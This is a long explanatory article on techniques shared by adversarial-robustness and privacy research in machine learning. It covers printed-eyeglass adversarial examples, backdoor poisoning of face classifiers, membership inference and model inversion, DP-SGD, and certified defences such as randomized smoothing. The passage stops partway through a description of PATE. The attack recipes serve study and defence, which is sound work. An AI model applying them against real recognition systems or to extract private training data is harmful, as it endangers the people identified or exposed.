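# Techniques shared between adversarial robustness and privacy research in machine learning

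## The two research fields and the ideas they have in common

Adversarial robustness and privacy are two branches of research on the security of machine learning. Robustness researchers study whether a model still behaves correctly when someone tampers with its inputs or training data, while privacy researchers study what a model reveals about its training data. *From Robustness to Privacy and Back* (Asi, Ullman and Zakynthinou, 2023) describes the two literatures as "mostly separate". Yet researchers in each field have borrowed attacks, defences, proofs and testing rules from the other. This was possible because the two problems have a similar mathematical form.

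A face classifier illustrates both problems. Suppose a company trains one to open its office door. The classifier takes a photograph, computes a confidence between 0 and 1 for each employee, and outputs the name with the highest confidence. During training, an algorithm goes through labelled photographs and adjusts the classifier's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce the loss. The loss measures error and is high when the right name gets a low confidence.

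### Attackers who want a wrong answer

Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2016), in *Accessorize to a Crime*, fooled face-recognition networks with printed eyeglass frames. They started from an earlier recipe: take a photograph $x$ and look for the change $r$ that minimizes

$$|f(x+r) - h_t| + \kappa\,|r|$$

Here $f(x+r)$ is the network's list of confidences for the changed photograph, $h_t$ is the list the attacker wants (all the confidence on one target person), and $\kappa$ sets how heavily a visible change is penalized. A neural network is differentiable, so an attacker who has the weights can compute which way to adjust each pixel and repeat the adjustment until the network's answer changes. Sharif and colleagues restricted the change to the area covered by a pair of eyeglass frames, then printed the frames and wore them.

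Three of the researchers wore frames designed only to get them misidentified, and they succeeded at least 80% of the time. Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. One man was identified as the actress Milla Jovovich 87.87% of the time, but another was identified as the actor Clive Owen only 16.13% of the time. One of the networks in these tests covered only ten people and the other 143, so these rates may not hold for a system with millions of faces.

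The altered photograph is an *adversarial example*, an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. One explanation for why such small changes work is that networks rely on *non-robust features*, patterns that predict the label well but are invisible to people and easily disturbed.

An insider can also attack before training starts. *Data poisoning* means adding or altering training records to change what a model learns, and a *backdoor* is poisoning that makes the model misbehave only when a chosen trigger appears in the input. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added about 50 poisoned images to a training set of roughly 600,000. More than 90% of the time, the trained model then responded to the trigger with the name the attacker had chosen. Reading glasses could serve as the trigger, and the attacker did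 not need to know the model or the rest of the data.

Ordinary accuracy tests do not detect this kind of backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes a reproduction of a backdoor triggered by sunglasses. The poisoned network classified 97.8% of clean photographs correctly, but the sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time.

### Attackers who want information

In *membership inference*, an attacker guesses whether a given record was in the training data. The answer reveals little in the office door example, since everybody knows who works there, but it would reveal a diagnosis if the photographs came from a clinic's patients.

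The attack works because models often behave differently on examples from their training set, typically with higher confidence. The simplest version just calls a photograph a member if the confidence in the right name exceeds some threshold. According to *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (2019), this does nearly as well as a more elaborate attack that Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*. Their attack uses *shadow models*, which the attacker trains to learn how the target behaves with and without a given record:

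1. The attacker gathers or synthesizes data similar to the target's training data and trains several shadow models on parts of it.
2. The attacker queries each shadow model with records from inside and outside its own training set, and labels the outputs "in" or "out".
3. A separate classifier learns to tell the "in" outputs from the "out" outputs.
4. The attacker feeds that classifier the real target's output on the record in question.

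Shokri and colleagues trained models on sets of 10,000 shopping records through Google's and Amazon's commercial services. The attack reached a median accuracy of 94% against the Google models and 74% against the Amazon models, compared with 50% for guessing.

Average accuracy turned out to be a poor measure, though, because two attacks can both score a little above 50% when one identifies a handful of people with certainty and the other identifies no one with certainty. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) therefore argued for reporting the *true positive rate* (TPR), the share of members an attack identifies, while holding the *false positive rate* (FPR), the share of non-members it mislabels as members, at 0.1% or less.

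Their own attack, LiRA, trains shadow models with and without the photograph and fits a bell curve to each group's confidences. It then checks which curve makes the target model's confidence more likely. At low false positive rates, LiRA was ten times as powerful as earlier attacks, and *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) still ranks it as the leading attack of its kind at those rates.

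*Model inversion* reconstructs recognizable training content, such as a face, from a model. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) started with only a person's name and access to the classifier, and searched for the image that maximized the classifier's confidence in that name. People hired online then used the recovered image to try to pick the person out of a line-up. For the simplest of three networks, they were right more than 80% of the time on average.

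Model inversion is almost the same computation as the eyeglass attack. Both use the network's gradient to change pixels, but the eyeglass attack stays close to a real photograph, while inversion makes whatever changes most increase the network's confidence. The result is a picture of what the network associates with a name. Shokri and colleagues point out that this picture is not an actual member of the training set, but that gives little privacy when each name belongs to one person. *The Secret Revealer* describes a later attack that produces better pictures by using public images to learn what faces look like in general. It improved identification by about 75% over existing work.

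*Training-data extraction* makes a generative model output text or images it memorized. *Model extraction* copies a model's behaviour by querying it and training a substitute on its outputs. The attacker can then study the substitute freely.

### What the attacker knows

Whether any of this is a realistic threat depends on the attacker's access. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, places attackers from both fields on one scale. A *white-box* attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture and training data, though many researchers use the term for anyone who has the weights. A *black-box* attacker has little or no knowledge of the system and can at most send queries and read the answers. *Gray-box* attackers fall in between. A *label-only* attacker is a black-box attacker who sees only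 the predicted label, without confidence scores.

Hiding a model's confidence scores is simple but does not always prevent model inversion. Fredrikson and colleagues thought that inversion would "seem impossible" from labels alone, but later researchers managed it. Some adversarial attacks also need only labels, and the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) includes them among the attacks that have fooled face recognition.

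Hiding a model's weights does little to prevent membership inference. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* reports that black-box attacks are nearly as effective as white-box ones because a record's final loss is the best single clue to membership. However, an attack described as "black-box" can still depend on details that an outsider would have to guess. LiRA assumes that the attacker knows the target's architecture and training settings, as *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) notes.

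### Adversarial training

The standard defence against altered photographs is *adversarial training*: training a model on adversarial examples generated against it, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

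The weights are $\theta$, the photograph is $x$, its correct label is $y$, and $L$ is the loss. $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, usually a small ball, such as all changes that move no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The inner maximum is the attack, a search for the change in $\mathcal{S}$ that increases the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the photographs that the attack produces.

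Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, which takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves the result back inside the ball if it has left it, and repeats:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

A gradient-based search for the worst change to an image, run from 100,000 random starting points around single images, found no outliers. This suggests that the search usually gets close to the worst case that gradients can reach, but a worse change could still exist. *Certified robustness* methods prove that a prediction cannot change under any tampering below a stated size.

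### Differential privacy and DP-SGD

Privacy research began with the proof. *Differential privacy* (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, apply it to training. Take two training sets $d$ and $d'$ that are identical except that one contains a certain labelled photograph and the other does not. Let $\mathcal{M}$ be a randomized training algorithm, and write $P_d(S)$ for the probability that running it on $d$ produces a result in the set $S$. The algorithm is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair, in either order, and every set $S$ of possible results,

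$$P_d(S) \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,P_{d'}(S) + \delta$$

In words, no outcome becomes more than $e^{\varepsilon}$ times as likely because of one photograph, apart from a small allowance $\delta$, which should be smaller than one divided by the number of records. (This $\delta$ has nothing to do with the pixel change in the previous formula. The two fields picked the same letter.)

The definition translates directly into a limit on membership inference. Let $S$ be all the trained models that would lead an attacker to answer "member". The probability on the left is then the attack's true positive rate and the one on the right its false positive rate, so that

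$$\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR} + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can identify a given member more than about 0.27% of the time, ignoring $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the bound is almost 3,000 times the false positive rate, so at the same 0.1% rate it exceeds 100% and doesn't limit the attack.

The usual way to get such a guarantee is *DP-SGD*, a modified version of stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm. At each step it draws a random group of about $L$ photographs and computes for each one the gradient $g_i$, the direction in which that photograph would push the weights. It then does two unusual things. First it clips every gradient to a maximum length $C$:

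$$\bar g_i = g_i \,/\, \max\!\big(1,\ \|g_i\|_2 / C\big)$$

Then it adds random noise in proportion to that length before averaging:

$$\tilde g = \frac{1}{L}\Big(\sum_i \bar g_i + \mathcal{N}(0,\ \sigma^2 C^2 I)\Big)$$

Clipping ensures that no photograph can change the sum by more than $C$, and the noise hides a change of that size. The weights then move against $\tilde g$, as in normal training. Each step leaks a little information about the data, so an accounting method has to add up the privacy losses. For 10,000 steps, each on about 1% of the data, with $\sigma = 4$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Abadi and colleagues proved $\varepsilon \approx 1.26$, while the best earlier accounting method gave 9.34 for the same algorithm.

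The differential privacy guarantee holds even against an attacker who sees all the weights and may control the rest of the training data, but providing it reduces accuracy. The survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) reports that the noise often degrades performance significantly, and that results depend heavily on the clipping threshold, the noise level and other settings.

The strength of a privacy guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. Sharif and colleagues trained on about 40 photographs per person, and a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 1$ for each photograph would weaken to $\varepsilon = 40$ for someone who contributed 40. The post *How to deploy machine learning with differential privacy?* distinguishes this example-level protection from user-level protection, which covers everything a person contributed and is harder to achieve.

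### The shared structure

Defences against adversarial examples and differential privacy both limit how much an output can change when an input changes slightly. When the adversarial example is an altered photograph, the input is the photograph given to the trained classifier, and the output is a label. In differential privacy, the input is the whole training set, which changes by one record, and the output is the trained model.

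Pinot, Yger and colleagues (2019), in *A unified view on differential privacy and robustness to adversarial examples*, made the parallel exact. They looked at randomized procedures and measured the gap between two distributions of outputs with the Rényi divergence, a family of measures whose limiting case gives ordinary differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. Their condition for a robust classifier is that any two inputs within distance $\alpha$ of each other satisfy

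$$D_\lambda\big(\mathcal{M}(x), \mathcal{M}(x')\big) \le \varepsilon$$

Their condition for privacy is the same inequality, applied to databases instead of photographs. As they note, the proof follows from the definitions, so the result restates one field's condition in the other's terms. It does not make a privately trained face classifier immune to trick eyeglasses, because DP-SGD limits how much a training photograph affects the weights, while the eyeglasses change a photograph submitted after training. Protecting against them requires adding noise to that later photograph, as in *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes the majority vote.

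The two fields also differ in how similar the outputs must be. Adversarial robustness only requires a classifier to give the same answer for the altered photograph as for the original, and its confidence scores may change. Differential privacy requires the whole probability distribution over the algorithm's possible outputs to stay nearly the same when one person's data changes.

Poisoning is the robustness problem closest to privacy, because both concern changes to the training records. But Asi and colleagues point out that privacy must hold around every possible dataset, while a robust algorithm only has to cope with typical ones. Robust algorithms, however, can often tolerate changes to a constant fraction of the records, whereas private algorithms typically tolerate changes to only a small number.

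### What the fields borrow, and what counts as evidence

Attacks are the easiest technique for one field to borrow from the other, because an attack only has to work. A borrowed defence needs new tests, because its designers had a different threat in mind. A proof technique remains valid if the new problem meets its assumptions. The inequality above, for example, holds whether a record or a pixel changes. Researchers can also borrow a rule for testing. After attacks broke a series of defences, robustness researchers learned to insist on *adaptive attacks*, which are designed with full knowledge of the defence under test. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) applies the same rule to privacy.

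How much to trust a borrowed technique depends on the kind of evidence for it. A theorem applies to every attacker that meets its assumptions, including those nobody has thought of yet, though the bound may be too loose to be useful. Most defences have no such proof. Vassilev and colleagues observe that advances in the area tend to be empirical and that new attacks may undo them.

In a privacy audit, researchers plant *canaries*, records whose leakage they can measure, in the training data and then attack the trained model. This gives a lower bound on the leakage, so an audit can refute a claimed $\varepsilon$ but can never confirm one. Controlled experiments can isolate cause and effect, but only for the models and datasets tested. An adaptive attacker who re-tests a defence and breaks it shows conclusively that it fails, but a defence that survives has only withstood that attacker. Attacks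 on deployed systems show that a danger exists outside the laboratory, but outsiders seldom know enough about the system to explain why the attack worked. Surveys, standards and software show which techniques people in each field know and use, not whether those techniques work.

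## Theorems that turn privacy noise into protection against altered inputs

The definition of differential privacy allows records to be things other than people. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) treated a single image as the database and its pixels as the records, and proved that sufficiently small changes to the image cannot change the classifier's answer. Their method, PixelDP, was the first certified defence to work on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Earlier certified defences only worked on small networks.

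### From noisy pixels to a certificate

In the office-door classifier example, an attacker may submit an altered version $x'$ of an employee's photograph $x$. PixelDP can measure the size of the alteration in several ways, but the usual one is Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in each pixel, with brightness running from 0 to 1. An alteration of size 1 could turn one pixel from black to white, or change 1,000 pixels by about 8 brightness levels out of 255.

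The proof has four steps:

1. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel. Privacy researchers already knew how much noise it takes to hide a change of size $r$. The noisy image satisfies the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ inequality, for any two images at distance $r$ or less, if $\varepsilon \le 1$ and
$$\sigma = \frac{r\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}$$
2. Run the network on the noisy image. Any computation on the output of a differentially private algorithm keeps the guarantee, a property called *post-processing*. Nobody has to analyse the network itself, which is why the method works for very large ones.
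3. Average each name's score over many draws of the noise. Write $E_k(x)$ for the expected score of name $k$, which lies between 0 and 1. Lecuyer and colleagues proved that it is stable: $E_k(x) \le e^{\varepsilon}E_k(x') + \delta$. To see this, apply the privacy inequality to the event "the score exceeds $t$" and integrate over $t$ from 0 to 1.
4. Compare the top two names. Let their expected scores on the original photograph be $p_A$ and $p_B$. By step 3, the top score can fall no lower than $(p_A-\delta)/e^{\varepsilon}$, and the runner-up's can rise no higher than $e^{\varepsilon}p_B+\delta$. The top name therefore still wins if
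$$p_A > e^{2\varepsilon}\,p_B + (1+e^{\varepsilon})\,\delta$$

Suppose $\sigma = 0.5$, and the expected scores are 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the right-hand side is about 0.78, so the condition holds. Solving the noise formula for $r$ gives a certified radius of about 0.16. An attacker could therefore change a single pixel by 41 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by a little over one level each, and the classifier would still output Alice. The best choice of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ for these scores only raises the radius to about 0.195.

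In privacy, people often read $\delta$ as the probability that the guarantee fails. Scores never exceed 1, so a failure with probability $\delta$ can change an expected score by at most $\delta$. The condition in step 4 already allows for that change, so $\delta$ is not the probability that the certificate fails.

The other difference is that PixelDP averages the network's scores over many noisy copies of the photograph. It needs the expected score to be stable but doesn't need to keep the photograph secret, so Lecuyer and colleagues did not have to add up privacy losses across the copies. If the photograph were secret, releasing hundreds of noisy copies would be a serious mistake, because the noise would average out. The remaining uncertainty is ordinary sampling error in the estimated scores. Lecuyer and colleagues typically needed 300 noisy copies to certify a prediction, which took 42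 times as long as a single run of the network.

For ImageNet, they put the noise inside an auto-encoder, a small network trained to reproduce its input, and placed it in front of Google's Inception network. The unprotected network classified 77.5% of test images correctly. With noise designed for alterations of size 0.1, accuracy fell to 68.3%. The *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies against alterations up to a given radius, was 59% at radius 0.09. A noisier version had a certified accuracy of 40% at radius 0.2, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 57.7%.

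### A larger radius from hypothesis testing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, kept the noise and replaced the proof. Their version, randomized smoothing, takes a majority vote over the noisy copies instead of averaging scores, so $p_A$ and $p_B$ are now the frequencies of the top two names. They proved that its answer cannot change within the radius

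$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is about 1.28, because 90% of the curve lies below 1.28 standard deviations. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius is about 0.64, four times the 0.16 from the PixelDP condition.

Suppose we know only that the network outputs Alice on 90% of the noisy copies of $x$. Of all the networks for which this is true, we want to find the one that outputs Alice least often on noisy copies of the altered photograph $x'$.

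This is a classic problem in statistics. Noisy copies of $x$ and $x'$ form two overlapping clouds of the same shape, and a statistician who receives one point has to guess which cloud it came from. According to the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best possible test here measures how far the point lies along the line from $x$ to $x'$ and applies a cut-off. The worst network does the same thing. It has a flat boundary at right angles to the attack, and outputs Alice only on the side where $x$'s cloud is concentrated. On noisy copies of $x'$ at distance $r$, this network outputs Alice with probability

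$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \frac{r}{\sigma}\right)$$

With only two names, Alice wins as long as this is above one half, which means $r < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. In the example, the limit on $r$ is $0.5 \times 1.28 = 0.64$.

For an alteration of size 0.16, PixelDP's privacy inequalities guarantee only that Alice's score stays above 0.33 and Bob's stays below 0.28. In the exact worst case for any network, Alice's score falls only to 0.83 and Bob's rises only to 0.17. PixelDP's bounds are looser because its proof summarizes the overlap between the two clouds in just two numbers, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, using a noise formula that is itself conservative. It then applies the factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ twice, once for each name. An intermediate proof by Li and colleagues (2018) used the Rényi divergence instead, and it guarantees protection against alterations up to about 0.52 in this example.

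Nobody can certify a distance greater than 0.64 without knowing more about the network, because the flat-boundary network changes its answer just beyond that distance. Cohen and colleagues call their bound "tight" in this sense. A particular network can still be much more robust than its certificate. The researchers construct one whose smoothed answer never changes, however large the alteration, even though its certified radius can be made arbitrarily close to zero.

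On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. Certifying images at radius 3 required so much noise that ordinary accuracy was only 44%. These results come from a different network than PixelDP's, so the two papers are only roughly comparable. But they also applied both PixelDP's formula and their own to the same network, and their own certified more images.

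These certificates take a lot of computation. Each one used 100,000 noisy copies of the image and took 110 seconds on a single graphics card, with at most a 0.1% chance that the stated radius was wrong. The number of copies also limits the radius: even if all 100,000 produce the same answer, the method can't certify much beyond $4\sigma$. A prediction without a certificate took only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close.

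An attacker can also make the classifier abstain often by pushing the vote towards a tie, even when the alteration is inside the certified radius. In the office example, the attacker still couldn't get in as someone else, but could keep Alice out.

### Privacy theory comes back

Cohen and colleagues dropped the name PixelDP because their "improved analysis does not involve differential privacy". This turned out to be only half true, because privacy researchers were moving to hypothesis testing at about the same time, and the privacy researchers' new definition leads to the same radius.

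In *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019), Dong, Roth and Su define *f-DP*, which states privacy directly as a limit on hypothesis tests. An attacker sees an algorithm's output and tries to decide which of two neighbouring inputs produced it. The attacker can raise a false alarm or miss a real difference, and reducing one error increases the other. An algorithm is $f$-DP if every test with false positive rate $a$ has a miss rate of at least $f(a)$. The earlier bound on membership inference, $\mathrm{TPR} \le e^{\varepsilon}\cdot\mathrm{FPR}+\delta$, limits the same trade-off with a straight line. With f-DP, the limit can be a curve that fits the noise exactly. For Gaussian noise and inputs at distance $r$, the curve is

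$$G_\mu(a) = \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(1-a)-\mu\big), \qquad \mu = r/\sigma$$

*Adaptive Randomized Smoothing* (Lyu, Shaikh and colleagues, 2024) used f-DP to reconnect smoothing with privacy theory. It treats the classifier's output as a test for tampering. Suppose the test reports tampering whenever the network outputs Bob. The test's false positive rate is then $p_B$, the probability that the network outputs Bob on the original photograph. By f-DP, the network outputs Bob on the altered photograph with probability at most $1-f(p_B)$.

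A second test raises an alarm whenever the network outputs anything other than Alice. Its false positive rate is $1-p_A$, and it misses the tampering whenever the network still outputs Alice, so that must happen with probability at least $f(1-p_A)$. Alice therefore keeps winning if

$$f(1-p_A) \ge 1 - f(p_B)$$

Putting in the Gaussian curve and solving for $r$ gives exactly Cohen and colleagues' formula. So PixelDP's small radius came from the version of differential privacy it used, not from treating pixels as records. In his monograph *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), Zhao again presents the technique under the heading "Randomized Smoothing via Privacy".

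Pinot and colleagues proved an equivalence between robustness and privacy, but their definition of robustness is slightly weaker than privacy because it lets a share $\gamma$ of natural inputs violate its condition. The two definitions coincide only when $\gamma = 0$. Based on this connection, Pinot and colleagues suggest using one set of tools where an application needs both properties, privacy noise as a defence against adversarial examples, and robustness-testing software to check privacy.

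Their note is purely theoretical and reports no certified accuracy. Its main result could not provide one on its own, because limiting the divergence between two output distributions doesn't guarantee that they share the same top label. A vote of 51% to 49%, for example, can flip after a tiny shift. A certificate also requires the margin between the top two labels, which PixelDP and randomized smoothing measure separately for each image.

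### Defences with several steps

Lyu and colleagues wanted to use privacy theory's *composition* theorems, which add up the privacy loss when an analyst asks several questions and chooses each one after seeing the earlier answers. Re-deriving a known formula isn't very useful in itself.

Defences that adjust themselves to each image have the same structure. Some earlier ones chose the noise level by examining the submitted photograph. But an attacker who alters the photograph may also alter that choice, so a certificate that assumes a fixed noise level doesn't apply. The f-DP solution is to let every step see the photograph only through noise. If two Gaussian steps have privacy parameters $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, their combination has $\mu = \sqrt{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2}$, even when the second step depends on the first one's output. For $k$ steps with noise levels $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$, the certified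 radius is

$$r = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{k} 1/\sigma_i^2}}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

In the Alice example, two steps with noise of about 0.71 each give the same radius as one step with noise of 0.5, which is 0.64, if the vote is the same. Adapting to the image therefore does not reduce the radius in the formula.

Lyu and colleagues used the two steps against an attacker who may change every pixel by up to a fixed amount (the $L_\infty$ setting). Randomized smoothing is weak in this setting because tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large Euclidean distance. Converting a Euclidean radius into a per-pixel one means dividing by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of pixel values. For a colour image of 160 by 160 pixels, this reduces a radius of 0.64 to about 0.0023, which is less than one brightness level out of 255.

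The first step uses a noisy copy of the image to predict a mask, which fades out the parts that don't matter for the task. The second step adds noise to the masked image. Changes to the faded parts have little effect, so this step needs less noise for the same guarantee. A classifier then combines the outputs of both steps.

The gain depends on how much of the image is irrelevant. In a test on photographs of faces, the task was to tell whether the mouth was slightly open. At a per-pixel radius of 0.004, about one brightness level, certified accuracy rose from 45.0% with ordinary smoothing to 79.3%. On ImageNet, where the relevant part of the image is often much larger, it rose from 48.9% to 50.5% at radius 0.001, and from 21.7% to 23.1% at radius 0.005 with more noise. The face task suited the method unusually well, so the ImageNet results are probably a better guide to its general performance.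 The method also roughly doubled the computing time, from about 12 to 26 seconds per certificate on small images. The mask doesn't help against Euclidean attacks, because the attacker can concentrate the entire allowed change on the pixels that remain visible.

Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, extended the idea from two steps to many. A diffusion model generates an image by starting from pure noise and removing a little at each step. Their method steers these steps towards the submitted photograph and counts each steered step as a private query about it. A *privacy filter*, also borrowed from privacy research, keeps a running total of the privacy loss and stops the steering when the privacy budget runs out. A standard classifier then labels the finished image, and Cohen and colleagues' formula applies with the total noise level $\sigma$.

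They tested this on 250 ImageNet images and reported certified accuracy only at radius zero, meaning the share of images that got a correct answer with a certificate of any size:

| Method | $\sigma = 1.0$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ | $\sigma = 2.0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing with one denoising step | 62.0% | 38.4% | 26.8% |
| DensePure (many unsteered steps, 5 votes) | 61.6% | 45.6% | 31.2% |
| Steered denoising (5 votes) | 60.4% | 46.8% | 32.0% |

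At the two higher noise levels, steering clearly beats a single denoising step. But its lead over DensePure, an earlier method without steering, is three images at $\sigma = 1.5$ and two at $\sigma = 2.0$, which could easily be chance. At $\sigma = 1.0$, steering comes last. So far, these results are better evidence that the privacy analysis can handle a long chain of steps than that the resulting defence is stronger.

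*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) also applies the same f-DP interpretation beyond altered photographs, using it to certify training and prediction together.

### What a certificate leaves open

None of these certificates protects the people in the training set, because the noise is there to hide changes to photographs submitted after training. Lecuyer and colleagues describe the two uses of differential privacy as "completely different and orthogonal", and *Scalable Differential Privacy with Certified Robustness in Adversarial Learning* (2019) also points out that PixelDP does not keep the training data private. (A later proposal called Robust Privacy runs the argument the other way, from robustness to privacy.)

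Protection against one kind of alteration also may not carry over to another. In tests on small images, PixelDP did about as well against Euclidean attacks as an adversarially trained network from Mądry's laboratory. When the attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.06, PixelDP's accuracy fell to zero, while the other network's was 22%. The printed eyeglass frames are even further outside the range of protection. If a pair of frames changed just 1,000 pixels by 100 brightness levels each, the alteration would have a Euclidean size of about 12, roughly 20 times the radius in the Alice example.

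*Breaking certified defenses* (2020) describes adversarial examples with large alterations that the classifier labels wrongly but still certifies as robust. These certificates are mathematically valid. The wrong label is stable because the attacker has moved the image far from the original and deep into the wrong category.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) build a broader criticism on this point in *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security*. A certificate gives a distance within which the answer stays the same, but it does not show that the answer is right or that the image is unaltered. In their extreme example, a classifier that gives every input the same answer with a score of 0.75 would certify everything and be useless. They add that publishing certificates may help attackers by showing them where not to search for adversarial examples. They also worry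 that users who hear the word "guarantee" will drop other precautions, resulting in "security theater".

There seems to be no published rebuttal, but the paper itself addresses two objections. One is that partial protection is better than none. Cullen and colleagues accept this, but think the false confidence is likely to outweigh the benefit. The other is that certificates are currently a research tool for specialists, who understand their limits. They reply that other people will eventually rely on these systems and may not understand those limits. Both replies predict how people will behave, and the paper does not measure whether users of certified models become careless.

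The technical part of the criticism is right, but it weakens the guarantee less than the title suggests. Suppose a submitted photograph has a certified radius of 0.64 and the attacker cannot make alterations larger than 0.5. Then the original photograph lies inside the certified region, so the classifier would have given it the same answer. If that answer is wrong, the alteration did not cause the error. This reasoning depends on the assumed limit on alterations, and an attacker who can wear printed glasses has no reason to stay within it.

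## Theorems that turn private training into protection against poisoned data

Privacy theory applies directly to data poisoning, whereas researchers had to treat pixels as records to use it against altered photographs. An attacker who plants photographs in the training set changes the records that differential privacy covers, so a company that trains its face classifier privately also gets some protection against poisoning. The amount of protection depends on how many records the attacker controls.

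### From one record to several

The definition of differential privacy compares two training sets that differ in one record. To compare sets that differ in $k$ records, change the records one at a time. Each change multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$, so with $\delta = 0$, a clean set $D$ and a poisoned set $\tilde D$ satisfy

$$P_{\tilde D}(S) \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,P_D(S)$$

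Privacy researchers call this *group privacy*. It is also why a per-photograph guarantee is weaker for someone who contributed many photographs.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned group privacy into a limit on poisoning. They give the attacker a cost $C$, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants, and write $J$ for its average over the randomness in training. If the cost is never positive, an attacker who changes $k$ records can't push the average below

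$$J(\tilde D) \ge e^{k\varepsilon} J(D)$$

For nonnegative costs, the factor is $e^{-k\varepsilon}$. The proof applies the privacy inequality to the event that the cost is below $a$ (or above $a$) and integrates over $a$, much as PixelDP does with its scores.

A suitable choice of cost gives a certificate for a single prediction. Suppose the classifier chooses between Alice and Bob, training is private with $\varepsilon = 0.5$, and 10% of training runs on clean data produce a model that outputs Bob for a certain photograph of Alice. Let the cost be $-1$ when the model outputs Bob and 0 otherwise. Then $J(D) = -0.1$, and after $k$ poisoned records the probability of Bob is at most $0.1\,e^{0.5k}$. This bound is 0.16 for one record, 0.27 for two and 0.45 for three, so Alice remains the more likely output. For four it is 0.74, so the theorem no longer rules out a successful attack, although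 one may not exist.

Alice wins here in the sense that most training runs output her name. A company that trains only one model on data with three poisoned records could still get "Bob" as the output up to 45% of the time. To use the certificate, it has to train many models and use their most common output.

Because of the exponent, certifying against large attacks requires a very small $\varepsilon$. Chen and colleagues used about 50 images to plant a backdoor in a face classifier. Certifying the Alice example against 50 records with this formula would require an $\varepsilon$ of about 0.03, which takes far more noise than most private training uses. With $\varepsilon = 8$, the formula can't certify against even one poisoned record unless Bob's probability starts below 0.02%.

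A small $\delta$ barely changes these numbers. With three poisoned records, $\delta = 10^{-5}$ adds about 0.00005 to Bob's probability. But the theorem's guarantee that no attacker can reduce a positive average cost to zero holds only when $\delta = 0$.

Ma and colleagues also attacked private learners to see how close they could get to the limit. Their attack picks the most influential records and adjusts them by gradient descent. In a toy problem with 317 points and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, changing ten points had little effect, but the attack grew stronger as the number of changed points rose from 20 to 100. They also made a classifier trained on data from 310 orthopaedic patients more likely to label a small cluster of abnormal spines as normal. In a third test, with $\varepsilon = 1$, changing 100 of 1,598 wine records substantially raised the predicted quality of a bad wine.

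In the wine test, the theorem only guarantees that the attacker's cost stays above $e^{-100}$ times its original value, which is practically no protection. The attacks didn't come close to that limit. Ma and colleagues suggest that the bound may be too pessimistic, because it uses nothing about the learner except its privacy, or that a better attack may exist.

### Splitting the data and counting votes

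There is a way to avoid the exponential, and the basic design comes from privacy research. Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016), in *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, introduced PATE, short for Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles. It works as follows:

1. Split the sensitive data into disjoint parts and train a separate "teacher" model on each.
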